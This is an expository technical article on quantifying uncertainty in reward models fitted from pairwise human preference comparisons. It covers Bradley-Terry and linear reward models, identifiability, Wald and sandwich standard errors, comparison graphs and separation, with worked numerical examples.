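# Uncertainty quantification for reward models fitted from pairwise preference data

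## Fitted rewards and the ways they can be uncertain

A reward model is a function that assigns a number, the reward, to a response given to a prompt. Developers of large language models fit these functions to human judgments, then use them in place of human judges, either to rank candidate responses or as the objective for further training of a language model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgments are usually choices between two responses, because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The fitted reward is an estimate from a limited number of these choices, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far off it may be.

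Each data point is a comparison in which an annotator reads a prompt x and two responses, a and b, and picks one. The outcome y is 1 if the annotator picks a and 0 if the annotator picks b.

### From choices to a score

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links choices to rewards by a single assumption:

P(y = 1) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function.

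Equal rewards give even odds. A difference of 1 gives a a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe the assumptions this formula makes about annotators. Every response has one fixed reward. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's reward and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases is a fresh draw from the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. In this account, each annotator's choice is fully predictable, and the only randomness is in which annotator is drawn from the population. The same formula also follows if each annotator's choice is itself partly random. One comparison cannot distinguish the two accounts, but showing the same annotator the same pair twice could,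 because a predictable annotator would repeat the first answer and the second would add no information.

Bradley-Terry scores work well for ranking a short list of competitors. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two language models, 130 models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons by the count that Sun and colleagues cite, over 26,000 per model on average. Training data for reward models look nothing like this. A typical response appears in one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, and nobody can estimate a separate score for each. The remedy dates from 1973, when Springall described the competitors by measured features and estimated a weight for each feature instead. For rewards this gives the linear reward model,

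r(x,a) = θ·φ(x,a),

where φ(x,a) is a fixed list of numbers describing the prompt and the response, and θ holds the weights to be estimated. Subtracting the two rewards leaves

P(y = 1) = σ(θ·z), with the feature difference z = φ(x,a) − φ(x,b).

This is a logistic regression of y on z with no intercept. Swapping the names a and b turns z into −z and must turn the probability p into 1 − p, which σ(θ·z + c) does only when c = 0. If a is always the response on the left of the screen, an added intercept measures the preference for the left side, which may be useful to know but is not part of the reward.

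Maximum likelihood picks the θ under which the observed choices are most probable. With p = σ(θ·z) for each comparison, it maximizes the sum of y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). Each term is simply log σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected one), and its negative is the training loss that Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives for reward models generally. Differentiating with respect to θ gives each comparison a score contribution,

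s = (y − p)z,

and at the maximum these contributions add up to zero. The score contribution is the pull of one comparison on θ: slight when the annotator's choice was the expected one, strong when it was a surprise.

Suppose that in 100 comparisons a cites a source, b does not, and the two are otherwise alike, so z = 1 every time. If annotators pick a in 70 of them, the fit sets p = 0.70, which means θ = log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. At this value, each of the 70 comparisons adds +0.3 to the gradient of the log-likelihood and each of the other 30 adds −0.7, so the gradient is zero. The log-likelihood has at most one peak as long as the z's span the feature space. The textbook standard error is computed from the curvature at that peak, given by the information matrix H = Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ.

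In practice, φ comes from a language model. The network turns the prompt and response into a vector, usually its internal state at the last token, and a linear layer turns that vector into one number. Liu, Shi and Sun give the lengths of these vectors as 768 for the small GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. If the developer freezes the network and fits only the linear layer, everything above still applies, with several thousand weights instead of one. Usually the developer trains the network too, on the same loss. The features then change during the fit, the reward is no longer linear in the parameters, and the loss can have many local minima instead of one.

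### What comparisons leave undetermined

The likelihood depends only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any choice probability. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If a poem written for one prompt has a reward of 3.1 and a proof written for another has a reward of 1.4, this is therefore no evidence that annotators would prefer the poem. Comparisons across prompts, which Sun and colleagues investigate, would determine the differences between the constants, but the standard practice is to compare responses to the same prompt.

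In the linear reward model, this problem means that the data cannot determine some of the weights. The length of the prompt is the same for both responses, so its entry in z is always zero and its weight could be anything. Traits of the annotator cancel in the same way. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a routine that fits choice models, shows this with commuters who choose between car and bus, where age can enter the model only through an interaction with something that differs between the two. The same problem arises when a feature could differ between responses but never does in the data. If the two responses in every pair had the same length, for example, the weight on response length would also be undetermined.

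This does not matter for many decisions, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change which response is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives the corresponding result for tasks with many steps, where people compare whole sequences: the choice probabilities determine the total reward of each sequence up to one constant, and the best policy does not depend on that constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that a constant added to every step can matter in tasks that end on success or failure and so vary in length. If each step has a reward of −1, the best policy finishes quickly. If 2 is added to the reward of every step, the best policy delays finishing, although comparisons between clips of equal length look the same in both cases.

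The free constant can also distort a measure of uncertainty. An ensemble is a set of separately trained reward models whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Suppose one member gives a and b the rewards 1.0 and 0.2, and another gives them 6.0 and 5.2. Both put a ahead of b by 0.8, so they agree about the comparison, yet the standard deviation of a's reward across the two is 3.5. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic test of uncertainty methods for reward models, adds a penalty that centers rewards around zero for this reason, and says practitioners often overlook this step. Measuring the spread of the difference r(x,a) − r(x,b) instead avoids the problem.

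The comparisons also don't determine the scale of the rewards. If an annotator's impression of a response is its reward plus an error, doubling all the rewards and errors leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model sets the scale by convention. It fixes the standard deviation of the difference between two responses' errors at π/√3, about 1.8, so one unit of reward is a little over half a standard deviation of the noise. A fitted reward of 2 is therefore large or small only relative to how erratically people choose.

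*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that choices with this kind of noise reveal how much better one option is than another. Without the noise, they would reveal only the order. If annotators had picked the response with the source 100 times out of 100, the maximum-likelihood weight would have been infinite.

Some people also label more consistently than others. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward difference by a factor that depends on the annotator's background. They have to fix part of that factor in advance, because a consistent annotator and a large reward difference would otherwise be indistinguishable in the data. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, makes the same point about attention. When attention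 is unknown, labels give information only about the product of attention and reward difference, so a 50–50 split can mean that two responses are equally good or that the flaw in one of them is hard to see. Unknown attention only rescales the rewards if it is the same for all pairs, but it can distort them more seriously if it varies between pairs.

### Standard error, interval and coverage

If another team repeated the study of cited sources with 100 fresh comparisons, it might count 66 choices for a, or 75, and would report a weight of 0.66 or 1.10 instead of 0.85. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over such repetitions. Researchers don't run these repetitions, so they have to estimate the standard error from the one data set they have, and most of the methods in this field are different ways of doing that. Under textbook assumptions, the standard error in this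 example is 0.22.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, in this case from 0.42 to 1.28. Applying σ to these endpoints gives choice probabilities of 60% and 78%. The 95% describes the method rather than this particular interval, which either contains the fixed true weight or does not. If 1,000 teams each ran the study and computed an interval this way, about 950 of the intervals should contain the true weight. The share that actually do is called the coverage.

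Coverage is the standard for judging an interval method, and it can be well below the nominal level. If the standard error is half as large as it should be, a nominal 95% interval has a coverage of about 67%, and readers cannot tell this from the interval alone.

People want these intervals for three kinds of decision. The first is which of two responses is better. Benchmarks commonly check whether a reward model scores the better answer higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 3. Liu, Lu and Sun instead test whether the difference could be zero. The second is which comparisons to label next. Annotators cost money, and labeling a comparison whose outcome is nearly certain adds little information. Liu, Shi and Sun treat this choice as an experimental design problem. The third is which response to select when searching for the highest fitted reward. Such a search tends to find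 responses whose reward the model overestimates, so some methods subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the fitted reward before selecting.

All these uses depend on uncertainty estimates that separate accurate reward predictions from inaccurate ones. To test this, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) ranks predictions by estimated uncertainty and measures the error on the more confident half. Its own method had the smallest errors on all three data sets, while older methods beat random selection by amounts that varied across data sets.

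### Where the error comes from

Annotators' choices would remain random even if the reward were known exactly. If the weight on citing a source were known to be 0.85, the next annotator would still have a 30% chance of picking the response without the source. Collecting 10,000 comparisons instead of 100 reduces the standard error from 0.22 to 0.02, but the odds of the next choice stay at 70–30. Machine-learning researchers call the randomness of the choice aleatoric uncertainty and the error in the reward epistemic uncertainty. The two are easy to confuse because some methods, as *RewardUQ* notes, treat a small gap between two fitted rewards as a sign of uncertainty. A small gap means the choice is hard to predict, but the estimate of that gap may rest on thousands of comparisons or almost none.

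Error in the fitted reward has four sources. The most familiar is chance variation in which comparisons are sampled and which option is chosen in each. The resulting standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it.

The results also depend on which annotators and prompts were sampled, and collecting more comparisons from the same few people does not make up for having few people. Suppose half the population picks the response with a source 90% of the time and the other half picks it 50% of the time, for an average of 70%. If 100 different annotators make one comparison each, the observed share varies from study to study with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If five annotators make twenty comparisons each, the standard deviation is 9.8 points. Using a few prompts for many comparisons has the same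 effect. Whether an analyst can account for this depends on what the data set records. PRISM, a data set with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, includes information about each participant alongside their choices.

Training can also add randomness. Logistic regression run to its unique optimum gives the same answer each time, so training only a linear layer on a frozen network avoids this source of uncertainty. When the whole network is trained, the new layer starts from random values and the data come in random order, so two runs on the same comparisons end with different weights. Sun and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and their theory includes a separate term for the shortfall. An ensemble whose members differ only in random seed captures the variation from training while holding the comparisons and annotators fixed.

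Finally, the preference model may be wrong. More data then bring the fit closer to the θ whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, but that θ may not describe what people value. Xing constructs a three-item example in which a majority prefers the better item in every pair, yet the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the second-best item first because annotators see some differences much more clearly than others.

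Textbook formulas measure sampling uncertainty and need two assumptions to exclude other sources. One is independence, which means that, given each comparison's z, the outcome of one comparison should not help predict the outcome of another. An annotator who dislikes bulleted lists and labels 300 comparisons violates this assumption, because the same dislike affects all 300. Liu, Lu and Sun assume independent draws even though their model lets consistency vary with the annotator's background.

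The other assumption is correct specification, which means that some value of θ reproduces the true choice probabilities. This fails if, for example, people want short answers to factual questions and long answers when they ask for a story, but the reward model has a single weight for length. Suppose the true weight is −1 for questions and +1 for stories, the two kinds of prompt are equally common, and the responses in each pair differ by one unit of length. The fitted weight then approaches zero as the number of comparisons grows. With 10,000 comparisons, the 95% interval extends about 0.04 on either side of the fitted weight and is far from the true weight for both kinds of prompt.

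## Standard errors when the preference model is correct

The textbook standard error comes from inverting the information matrix H. This works when H equals both the curvature of the log-likelihood and the variance of its gradient, which requires the comparisons to be independent and the preference model to be correct.

### From score contributions to a variance

Let θ* be the true parameter, so that annotators choose a with probability p = σ(θ*·z). At θ*, the score contribution s = (y − p)z has mean zero, because y equals p on average. Its variance is p(1 − p)zzᵀ, because y is a coin toss with probability p. Variances of independent terms add up, so the total score S(θ*) = Σs has variance

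Var(S) = Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ = H.

The curvature comes from differentiating once more. The derivative of σ(t) is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), so a small change δ in θ changes the total score by −Hδ. The fitted value θ̂ is the point where the total score is zero, which gives

0 = S(θ̂) ≈ S(θ*) − H(θ̂ − θ*), and therefore θ̂ − θ* ≈ H⁻¹S(θ*).

The error of the estimate is the random score at the truth divided by the curvature. Its variance is

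H⁻¹ Var(S) H⁻¹ = H⁻¹HH⁻¹ = H⁻¹.

The curvature formula follows from the logistic function, so it holds however annotators behave. Whether the formula for Var(S) holds depends on their behavior, and when it fails, the matrices no longer cancel.

Since S is a sum of many independent terms, it is approximately normal, and so is θ̂. The 95% Wald interval for the k-th weight is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the k-th diagonal entry of H⁻¹, with H evaluated at θ̂ because θ* is unknown. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) proves the result for a fixed set of items as the number of annotators grows. The proof allows annotators to make different numbers of comparisons but treats comparisons by the same person as independent.

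Some users of the model overlook this result. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic model as giving a point estimate without confidence intervals, and presents a Bayesian version as the remedy. Newton's method, a standard way to find the maximum, computes H at every step, so the intervals take almost no extra computation.

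With several features, the standard errors also depend on the off-diagonal entries of H. Suppose a reward model has two features, number of cited sources and length, and is fitted to 400 comparisons that are all close to even, so p(1 − p) is about 0.25. Suppose also that the differences in each feature have a mean square of 1. If the two differences are uncorrelated, each weight has a standard error of 0.10. If responses with more sources are usually longer and the correlation is 0.9, each standard error rises to 0.23, because few comparisons separate the effect of sources from the effect of length.

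### One pair of responses

Suppose 400 annotators compare the same two responses and 260 choose a. The only parameter is the reward difference, with z = 1 in every comparison. Its estimate is log(0.65/0.35) = 0.619. The information is 400 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 91, so the standard error is 1/√91 = 0.105 and the 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 0.82. This corresponds to a 60% to 70% probability of choosing a.

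If 396 of the 400 choose a instead, the estimate is log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60, but the information is only 400 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 3.96, so the standard error is 0.50. The interval for the reward difference runs from 3.61 to 5.58, almost five times as wide as before, although the interval for the probability is much narrower, at 97.4% to 99.6%. Annotators almost certainly prefer a, but the size of the gap is poorly known because differences of 4 and 5 predict nearly the same choices. Matching the earlier standard error of 0.105 would take about 9,200 comparisons.

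The estimate also depends on very few people. Two more choices for b would lower it from 4.60 to 4.18, whereas the same change in the first example would lower the estimate by only 0.02. Two more choices for a would raise it further, to 5.29, but the symmetric Wald interval does not reflect this asymmetry. The likelihood-ratio interval is an alternative that contains every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. Here it runs from 3.75 to 5.77. For 260 choices in 400, the two intervals agree to within 0.003.

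Near-certain choices are less of a problem when estimating a weight in a linear reward model, because a larger feature difference also makes the log-odds of a choice more sensitive to the weight. In the earlier example of 100 comparisons and a weight of 0.85 per cited source, the standard error was 0.22 when the responses differed by one source. If they differ by three sources, annotators choose the better-sourced response 93% of the time, but the standard error falls to 0.13. At six sources it rises to 0.21. The gain at three sources depends on the assumption that every additional source adds the same reward.

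### The comparison graph

The plain Bradley-Terry model gives each item a separate score. It is a special case of the linear reward model in which φ has one entry per item, so z is +1 for one item in the pair, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. The precision of a score difference depends on the comparison graph, which has a point for each item and a link for each pair that annotators have compared.

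Suppose annotators compare A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, and each pair splits 50–50. Each pair has information 100 × 0.25 = 25, so the estimated difference between its two scores has variance 1/25 = 0.04. If A and C are never compared directly, the estimated difference between their scores is the sum of these two independent estimates. Its variance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, for a standard error of 0.28. Extending the chain by another pair with the same number of comparisons and an even split would add another 0.04 to the variance.

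*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) uses a correspondence with electrical circuits that covers any graph. Each link acts as a resistor whose resistance is 1 divided by its information, m·p(1 − p) for m comparisons. The large-sample variance of a score difference is the effective resistance between the two items. Resistances in a chain add up, while parallel routes reduce the total. If annotators also compare A with C 100 times, again with an even split, the direct link of 0.04 runs parallel to the indirect route of 0.08, and the combined variance is 1/(25 + 12.5) = 0.027. The 200 comparisons that involve B reduce the variance as much as 50 more direct comparisons would.

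In a well-connected graph, the choice of opponents matters much less. Han and colleagues show that when each pair is compared at most once, the effective resistance between two items is close to the sum of two terms, one per item, each inversely proportional to that item's number of comparisons. When choices are nearly even, the variance of the estimated difference is about 4/d₁ + 4/d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the two items' comparison counts. An item with 400 comparisons contributes 0.01 and an item with 20 contributes 0.20, so adding comparisons to the first would barely reduce the variance.

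If the graph has separate pieces, the resistance between responses in different pieces is infinite, and the data cannot determine the difference in their rewards. In reward-model data, most responses appear only once, so only shared features connect the pieces.

### The reference item

Scores need a fixed zero point before software can report them. One convention sets the score of a reference item to zero, and another makes all the scores sum to zero. The choice changes the standard errors of individual items, as the chain of A, B and C shows:

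| Convention | SE of A | SE of B | SE of C | SE of A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the reference | 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| B is the reference | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Scores sum to zero | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

With A as the reference, the "score of C" is the difference between C and A, and its standard error is the standard error of that difference. The last column is the same in every row because the comparisons determine differences between scores. Wu and colleagues recommend the sum-to-zero convention, which they prove gives the smallest total variance. They also show that a badly chosen reference adds its own uncertainty to every other item's score.

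*Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2021) derives a formula for large random comparison graphs in which the variance of each reported score is the sum of a term for the item and a term for the reference item. Suppose the reference item has 20 near-even comparisons and two other items have 400 each. Each of the two then has a standard error of √(0.01 + 0.20) = 0.46. The standard error of the difference between their scores is only √(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.14, because the error from the reference item is common to both scores and cancels when they are subtracted. Combining the two reported standard errors as if they were independent would give 0.65.

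Publishing the full covariance matrix solves the problem but takes a lot of space. Firth and de Menezes proposed a shorter summary called quasi-variances. Each item gets one number q, chosen so that q₁ + q₂ is as close as possible to the variance of the difference for every pair. In the chain, the quasi-variances are 0.04 for A, 0 for B and 0.04 for C. Adding two of them gives the correct variance for that pair, with no special treatment of a reference item.

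These equations always have an exact solution for three items, but four items give six differences and only four quasi-variances, so the summary is generally approximate. For example, if the chain continues to a fourth item D, the variances of A − B and C − D add up to 0.08, while those of A − C and B − D add up to 0.16. Exact quasi-variances would make both totals equal to the sum of all four q's, so they cannot exist here. Quasi-variances work much better in large, well-connected graphs, where the variance of a difference is nearly a sum of one term per item.

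### When no finite estimate exists

If all 400 annotators choose a, the likelihood keeps rising as the reward difference grows, so it has no maximum. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same happens when an item beats every opponent. If an item always loses, its estimated reward goes to minus infinity.

Ford gave the exact condition for the plain Bradley-Terry model in 1957. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other at least once. If this fails for some division, either annotators never compared items across the two groups or one group won every such comparison. Wu and colleagues suggest analyzing such groups separately, since the data give little basis for comparing them.

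The corresponding problem for features is separation. Data are separated if some set of weights never gives the rejected response a higher reward than the chosen one, and gives the chosen one a higher reward in at least one comparison. Scaling up these weights then always improves the fit. A single feature can cause separation, for example if annotators always chose the response without an insult. Several features can also cause it jointly when none does alone. If the z's are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as comparisons, separation is certain whatever the annotators chose. Resampling a data set that has a finite estimate can also produce separated data.

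Software may not report the problem. The optimizer stops when further improvements become tiny, perhaps at a reward difference of 10. At that point, the information from 400 unanimous choices is only 0.018 and the standard error is 7.4. The Wald interval runs from about −4.5 to 24.5, so it includes zero, which would mean that annotators have no preference. But if the true difference were less than 4.7, the probability of 400 unanimous choices would be below 2.5%, so the data provide a useful lower limit, though no upper limit.

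A common remedy is a ridge penalty, which subtracts λθ²/2 from the log-likelihood to discourage very large weights. The estimate is then the most probable θ given the data, under a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. For 400 unanimous choices, the estimate is 4.48 with λ = 1 and 6.43 with λ = 0.1. Both estimates use the same data, so the difference between them comes entirely from the penalty. When the data are informative, the penalty has little effect. In the example with 260 choices in 400, λ = 1 changes the estimate only from 0.619 to 0.612.

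The penalty also narrows the interval, because it adds λ to the information. Suppose the true weight is 1 and 100 comparisons have z = 1. With λ = 5, the estimate averages about 0.80, and the standard error falls from 0.23 to about 0.19. Because the interval is narrower and centered too low, its coverage is about 85% instead of 95%. A Bayesian can still defend the interval, since its coverage is roughly 95% on average over true weights drawn from the prior, but this does not guarantee 95% coverage for one fixed weight far from zero.

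### Many items

The derivation of H⁻¹ assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the number of comparisons grows. When each new item adds a score parameter, maximum likelihood estimates can converge to the wrong values even if the preference model is correct and all comparisons are independent. Neyman and Scott described this problem for other models in 1948.

In a Bradley-Terry model, an estimate can converge to the wrong value as items are added, because each new item may bring one new parameter and only two comparisons. Suppose A and B each meet every one of n other items once. A has a true score of 0.69, B has −0.69 and all the others have 0, so the true difference between A and B is 1.39 and A would beat B 80% of the time. Items that beat both or lose to both get infinite scores and provide no information about the difference. Among the rest, 80% lost to A and beat B. The fit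 places each of these items halfway between A and B, so the fitted chance that A beats it is σ(half the fitted difference). To match the observed 80%, half the fitted difference must be 1.39. As n grows, the estimated difference therefore approaches 2.77, twice the true value, while its standard error shrinks toward zero.

In a full round robin, each new item is compared with all the others, so information about every existing score keeps growing. *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity* (Simons and Yao, 1999) proved that the maximum-likelihood scores are then consistent and asymptotically normal, provided every pair is compared the same number of times. With 1,000 items, a full round robin requires comparing all 499,500 pairs.

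Later work reduced the number of pairs that must be compared. In 2020, Han, Ye and colleagues studied designs in which annotators compare each pair of n items with probability p, which can shrink so quickly as n grows that most pairs are never compared. Their consistency result requires np, the average number of opponents per item, to be at least (log n)³, which is about 330 for 1,000 items. Their normality result, which the intervals need, requires p to be above roughly n^(−1/10), or about half of all pairs when n is 1,000. Gao and colleagues reduced the requirement for normality to np much larger than (log n)^1.5, which is about 18 for 1,000 items. This is close to the minimum, since a random graph tends to split into separate pieces once np drops below log n, about 7 here. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the theorems describe limits and don't establish how much larger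 than 18 is enough.

Gao and colleagues also assume that the true scores stay within a bounded range, but they need only one comparison per selected pair. Under these conditions, the error in an item's score is approximately its number of wins minus the expected number, divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over its own comparisons. The variance is therefore 1 divided by that sum, and computing it doesn't require inverting a large matrix. They also show that a popular alternative, which computes scores from a random walk on the comparison graph, has a larger variance than maximum likelihood.

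Real comparisons rarely form a random graph with equal probabilities, since new language models have few comparisons and popular ones have many. Han, Luo and Xu prove normality of the estimated score difference between a chosen pair of items on a fixed graph. Their condition requires the variance of this difference to be large compared with a remainder that depends on the weakest connections in the whole graph, so the same graph can satisfy it for one pair and fail it for another. In the example with A and B, suppose each meeting consists of L comparisons instead of one. The theorem requires L to be much larger than (log n)⁴ for the difference between two of the n ordinary items, and much larger than n(log n)⁴ for the difference between A and B. The difference between A and B has the smaller standard error, so the same remainder distorts its interval more.

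A model can include features in addition to item scores. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) finds that the combined estimates remain consistent if the number of features divided by p grows more slowly than n/log n. A linear reward model has no item scores, so new responses add comparisons without adding parameters. With a few dozen features and many thousands of independent comparisons, the original derivation of H⁻¹ applies, but the thousands of features in a language model's internal state can bring back the problem of too many parameters.

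## The sandwich estimator

When the preference model is correct, Var(S) equals H, so the variance H⁻¹ Var(S) H⁻¹ simplifies to H⁻¹. The sandwich estimator keeps the full product and estimates Var(S) from the observed choices, so it remains valid when the model is wrong. It still requires the comparisons to be independent.

### What a wrong model estimates

If the preference model is wrong, no true θ exists, so the fitted value θ̂ must be estimating something else. Let π be the probability that an annotator chooses a in a particular comparison, and let p = σ(θ·z) be the model's value for it. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood settles on the θ that maximizes the population average of

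π log p + (1 − π) log(1 − p).

Statisticians also call this best-fitting parameter, θ₀, the pseudo-true parameter. Setting the derivative to zero shows that (π − p)z has mean zero at θ₀. This can hold even if the model is wrong about every comparison, because its errors only have to cancel out when weighted by z. If the model is correct, θ₀ is the true parameter.

The first-order expansion of the score equation works around θ₀ just as it did around the true parameter, and gives θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ H⁻¹S(θ₀). The curvature is still H, and the total score S(θ₀) still has mean zero, by the definition of θ₀. Taking variances gives

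Var(θ̂) ≈ H⁻¹ Var(S(θ₀)) H⁻¹.

At this point the textbook argument assumes that each y has variance p(1 − p), which turns the middle matrix into H. The sandwich estimator drops this step. When comparisons are independent draws from a population, the variance of their total score is the sum of their mean squares, so a direct estimate is

M = Σ ssᵀ = Σ (y − p)²zzᵀ,

with p taken from the fitted model. A single squared score contribution is a very poor estimate of a variance, but the errors average out over many comparisons. The resulting variance estimate is H⁻¹MH⁻¹. Geyer (2013), in *5601 Notes*, explains the name by comparing M to a piece of ham between two pieces of bread.

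According to Stata's *sandwich estimate of variance*, statisticians generally credit Peter Huber with first mentioning the estimator, in 1967, and Halbert White with describing it independently in 1982. White showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong, but that the standard tests, including the likelihood-ratio test, become invalid. The likelihood-ratio interval therefore needs a correction too. With one parameter, the cutoff changes from 1.92 to 1.92 × M/H.

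### A worked example

Suppose the only feature is the number of cited sources. In 100 comparisons, a cites one more source than b (z = 1), and annotators choose a 75 times. In another 100, a cites three more sources (z = 3), and annotators choose it 80 times. A weight of log 3 = 1.10 would match the first group and a weight of (log 4)/3 = 0.46 would match the second, so no single weight matches both. The fit solves

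100(0.75 − σ(θ)) + 3 × 100(0.80 − σ(3θ)) = 0,

which gives θ̂ = 0.549.

| | z = 1 | z = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share choosing a | 75% | 80% | |
| Fitted probability p | 63.4% | 83.9% | |
| Score, Σ(y − p)z | +11.6 | −11.6 | 0 |
| H = Σp(1 − p)z² | 23.2 | 121.8 | 145.0 |
| M = Σ(y − p)²z² | 20.1 | 145.3 | 165.4 |

The second group, for example, contributes 9 × (80 × 0.161² + 20 × 0.839²) = 145.3 to M, which totals 165.4. The model-based standard error is 1/√145.0 = 0.083, and the sandwich standard error is √165.4/145.0 = 0.089. The 95% interval widens from 0.39–0.71 to 0.38–0.72.

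The sandwich standard error can also be smaller than the model-based one. If annotators chose a in 55 of the first 100 comparisons and 90 of the second 100, the weight would be 0.623, with a model-based standard error of 0.089 and a sandwich standard error of 0.082. Geyer gives an example with continuous data in which the middle of the sandwich is about half as large as the curvature, so the sandwich interval is 27% narrower than the model-based one.

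M and H also differ by chance. If the model in the first example were correct, M − H would vary from study to study with a standard deviation of about 8. The observed gap of 20 is therefore fairly strong evidence against the model, with a p-value of about 0.01. White's paper includes a test that compares the two matrices in this way. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) proposes a version for linear regression that tests each coefficient separately, because a wrong model can distort one coefficient's standard error without affecting another's.

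### Why the correction is usually small

In the example, the model's predictions are off by 12 percentage points in one group and 4 in the other, but the standard error changes by only 7% because the mean of a yes-or-no outcome determines its variance. If annotators choose a with probability π, the variance of y is π(1 − π).

Systematic disagreement between annotators does not make H wrong, as long as each comparison comes from a different randomly drawn annotator. In the earlier population, where half choose the response with a source 90% of the time and half choose it 50% of the time, the variance within the two halves averages 0.17, and the difference between the halves adds 0.04. The total of 0.21 equals the variance for a population in which everyone chooses that response 70% of the time.

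For independent comparisons, M and H therefore differ systematically only where the fitted probabilities are wrong. The average of (y − p)² is π(1 − π) + (π − p)², the true variance plus the squared error of the prediction. Subtracting p(1 − p) and simplifying gives, on average,

M − H = Σ (π − p)(1 − 2p)zzᵀ.

A comparison raises M above H if the model is overconfident about it, meaning that p is further from 50% than π on the same side. Suppose the model predicts 80%. Before multiplying by zzᵀ, the comparison contributes 0.16 to H, and it contributes 0.22 to M if the true probability is 70% but only 0.10 if it is 90%. In a fitted model, overconfident and underconfident errors partly offset each other because the weighted errors must sum to zero. The comparisons with large z usually determine whether M ends up above or below H, since their contributions grow with the square of z. In the worked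 example, the model is overconfident at z = 3, so the sandwich standard error is larger.

The correction can be large when the model is very confident and its fitted probabilities are wrong. A comparison with a fitted probability of 99% and a true probability of 90% contributes 0.098 to M, about ten times its contribution to H. A few such comparisons with large feature differences can dominate M.

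The correction can also be zero when the model is badly wrong, so agreement between the two standard errors is not evidence that the model is correct. In the earlier example, the true weight on length is −1 for questions and +1 for stories. The single fitted weight is close to zero, so every fitted probability is close to 50% and the factor 1 − 2p is close to zero. With 10,000 comparisons, both standard errors are 0.020, even though the true probability of choosing the longer response is 27% for questions and 73% for stories.

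Linear regression doesn't have this restriction, because the variance of the outcome can be anything. Buja and colleagues regress the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six tract characteristics. The sandwich standard error is 0.58 times the textbook one for median income and 1.84 times for the share of industrial buildings. They prove that without limits on the data, this ratio can take any positive value. They expect textbook errors to be too small more often than too large, because straight lines tend to fit worst at extreme values of a feature.

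In preference data, large corrections usually come from dependence between comparisons. The M defined above contains the square of each score contribution but no products of contributions from different comparisons, so it cannot account for an annotator whose habits affect many comparisons. In the earlier example with only five annotators, this dependence more than doubled the standard deviation. A clustered M accounts for it by adding the products within each cluster.

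### The same prompts or new ones

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if researchers repeated the study, so it depends on what changes between repetitions. The researchers could have new annotators judge the same prompts and responses, or draw new prompts and responses as well. In large samples, this choice hardly matters if the model is correct, but if the model is wrong, drawing new prompts adds further variation.

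Suppose every pair in the two groups of the worked example has the same choice probability as its group. If a repetition used the same 200 pairs, the variance of the total score would be

100 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 9 × 100 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 162.7,

and the standard error would be 0.088. If the repetition drew new pairs, the number with z = 1 would vary too. Each additional pair of this kind would pull the weight up, because the model predicts too few choices of a there. The squared prediction errors measure this effect. They add 100 × 0.116² + 900 × 0.039² = 2.7 to the variance and bring it to the M of 165.4.

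The difference can be much larger when annotators are predictable. If everyone always chose the shorter of two answers to a question and the longer of two stories, a repetition with the same 10,000 prompts would give the same fit, so the standard error would be zero. A repetition with new prompts would change the mix of questions and stories, which would make the standard error 0.020. Buja and colleagues show the same effect with data that lie exactly on a curve. Fitting a straight line to two samples of these data gives two different lines, although the outcome has no noise. They conclude that analysts should treat features as random whenever the model may be wrong.

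Treating prompts as random is usually right for reward models, since developers apply the reward to prompts that no annotator has seen. Treating them as fixed makes sense for a benchmark whose prompts never change. M is then too large on average, but estimating the smaller variance requires several choices on the same pair or on nearly identical pairs. With one choice per pair, an analyst cannot separate noise from prediction error in (y − p)².

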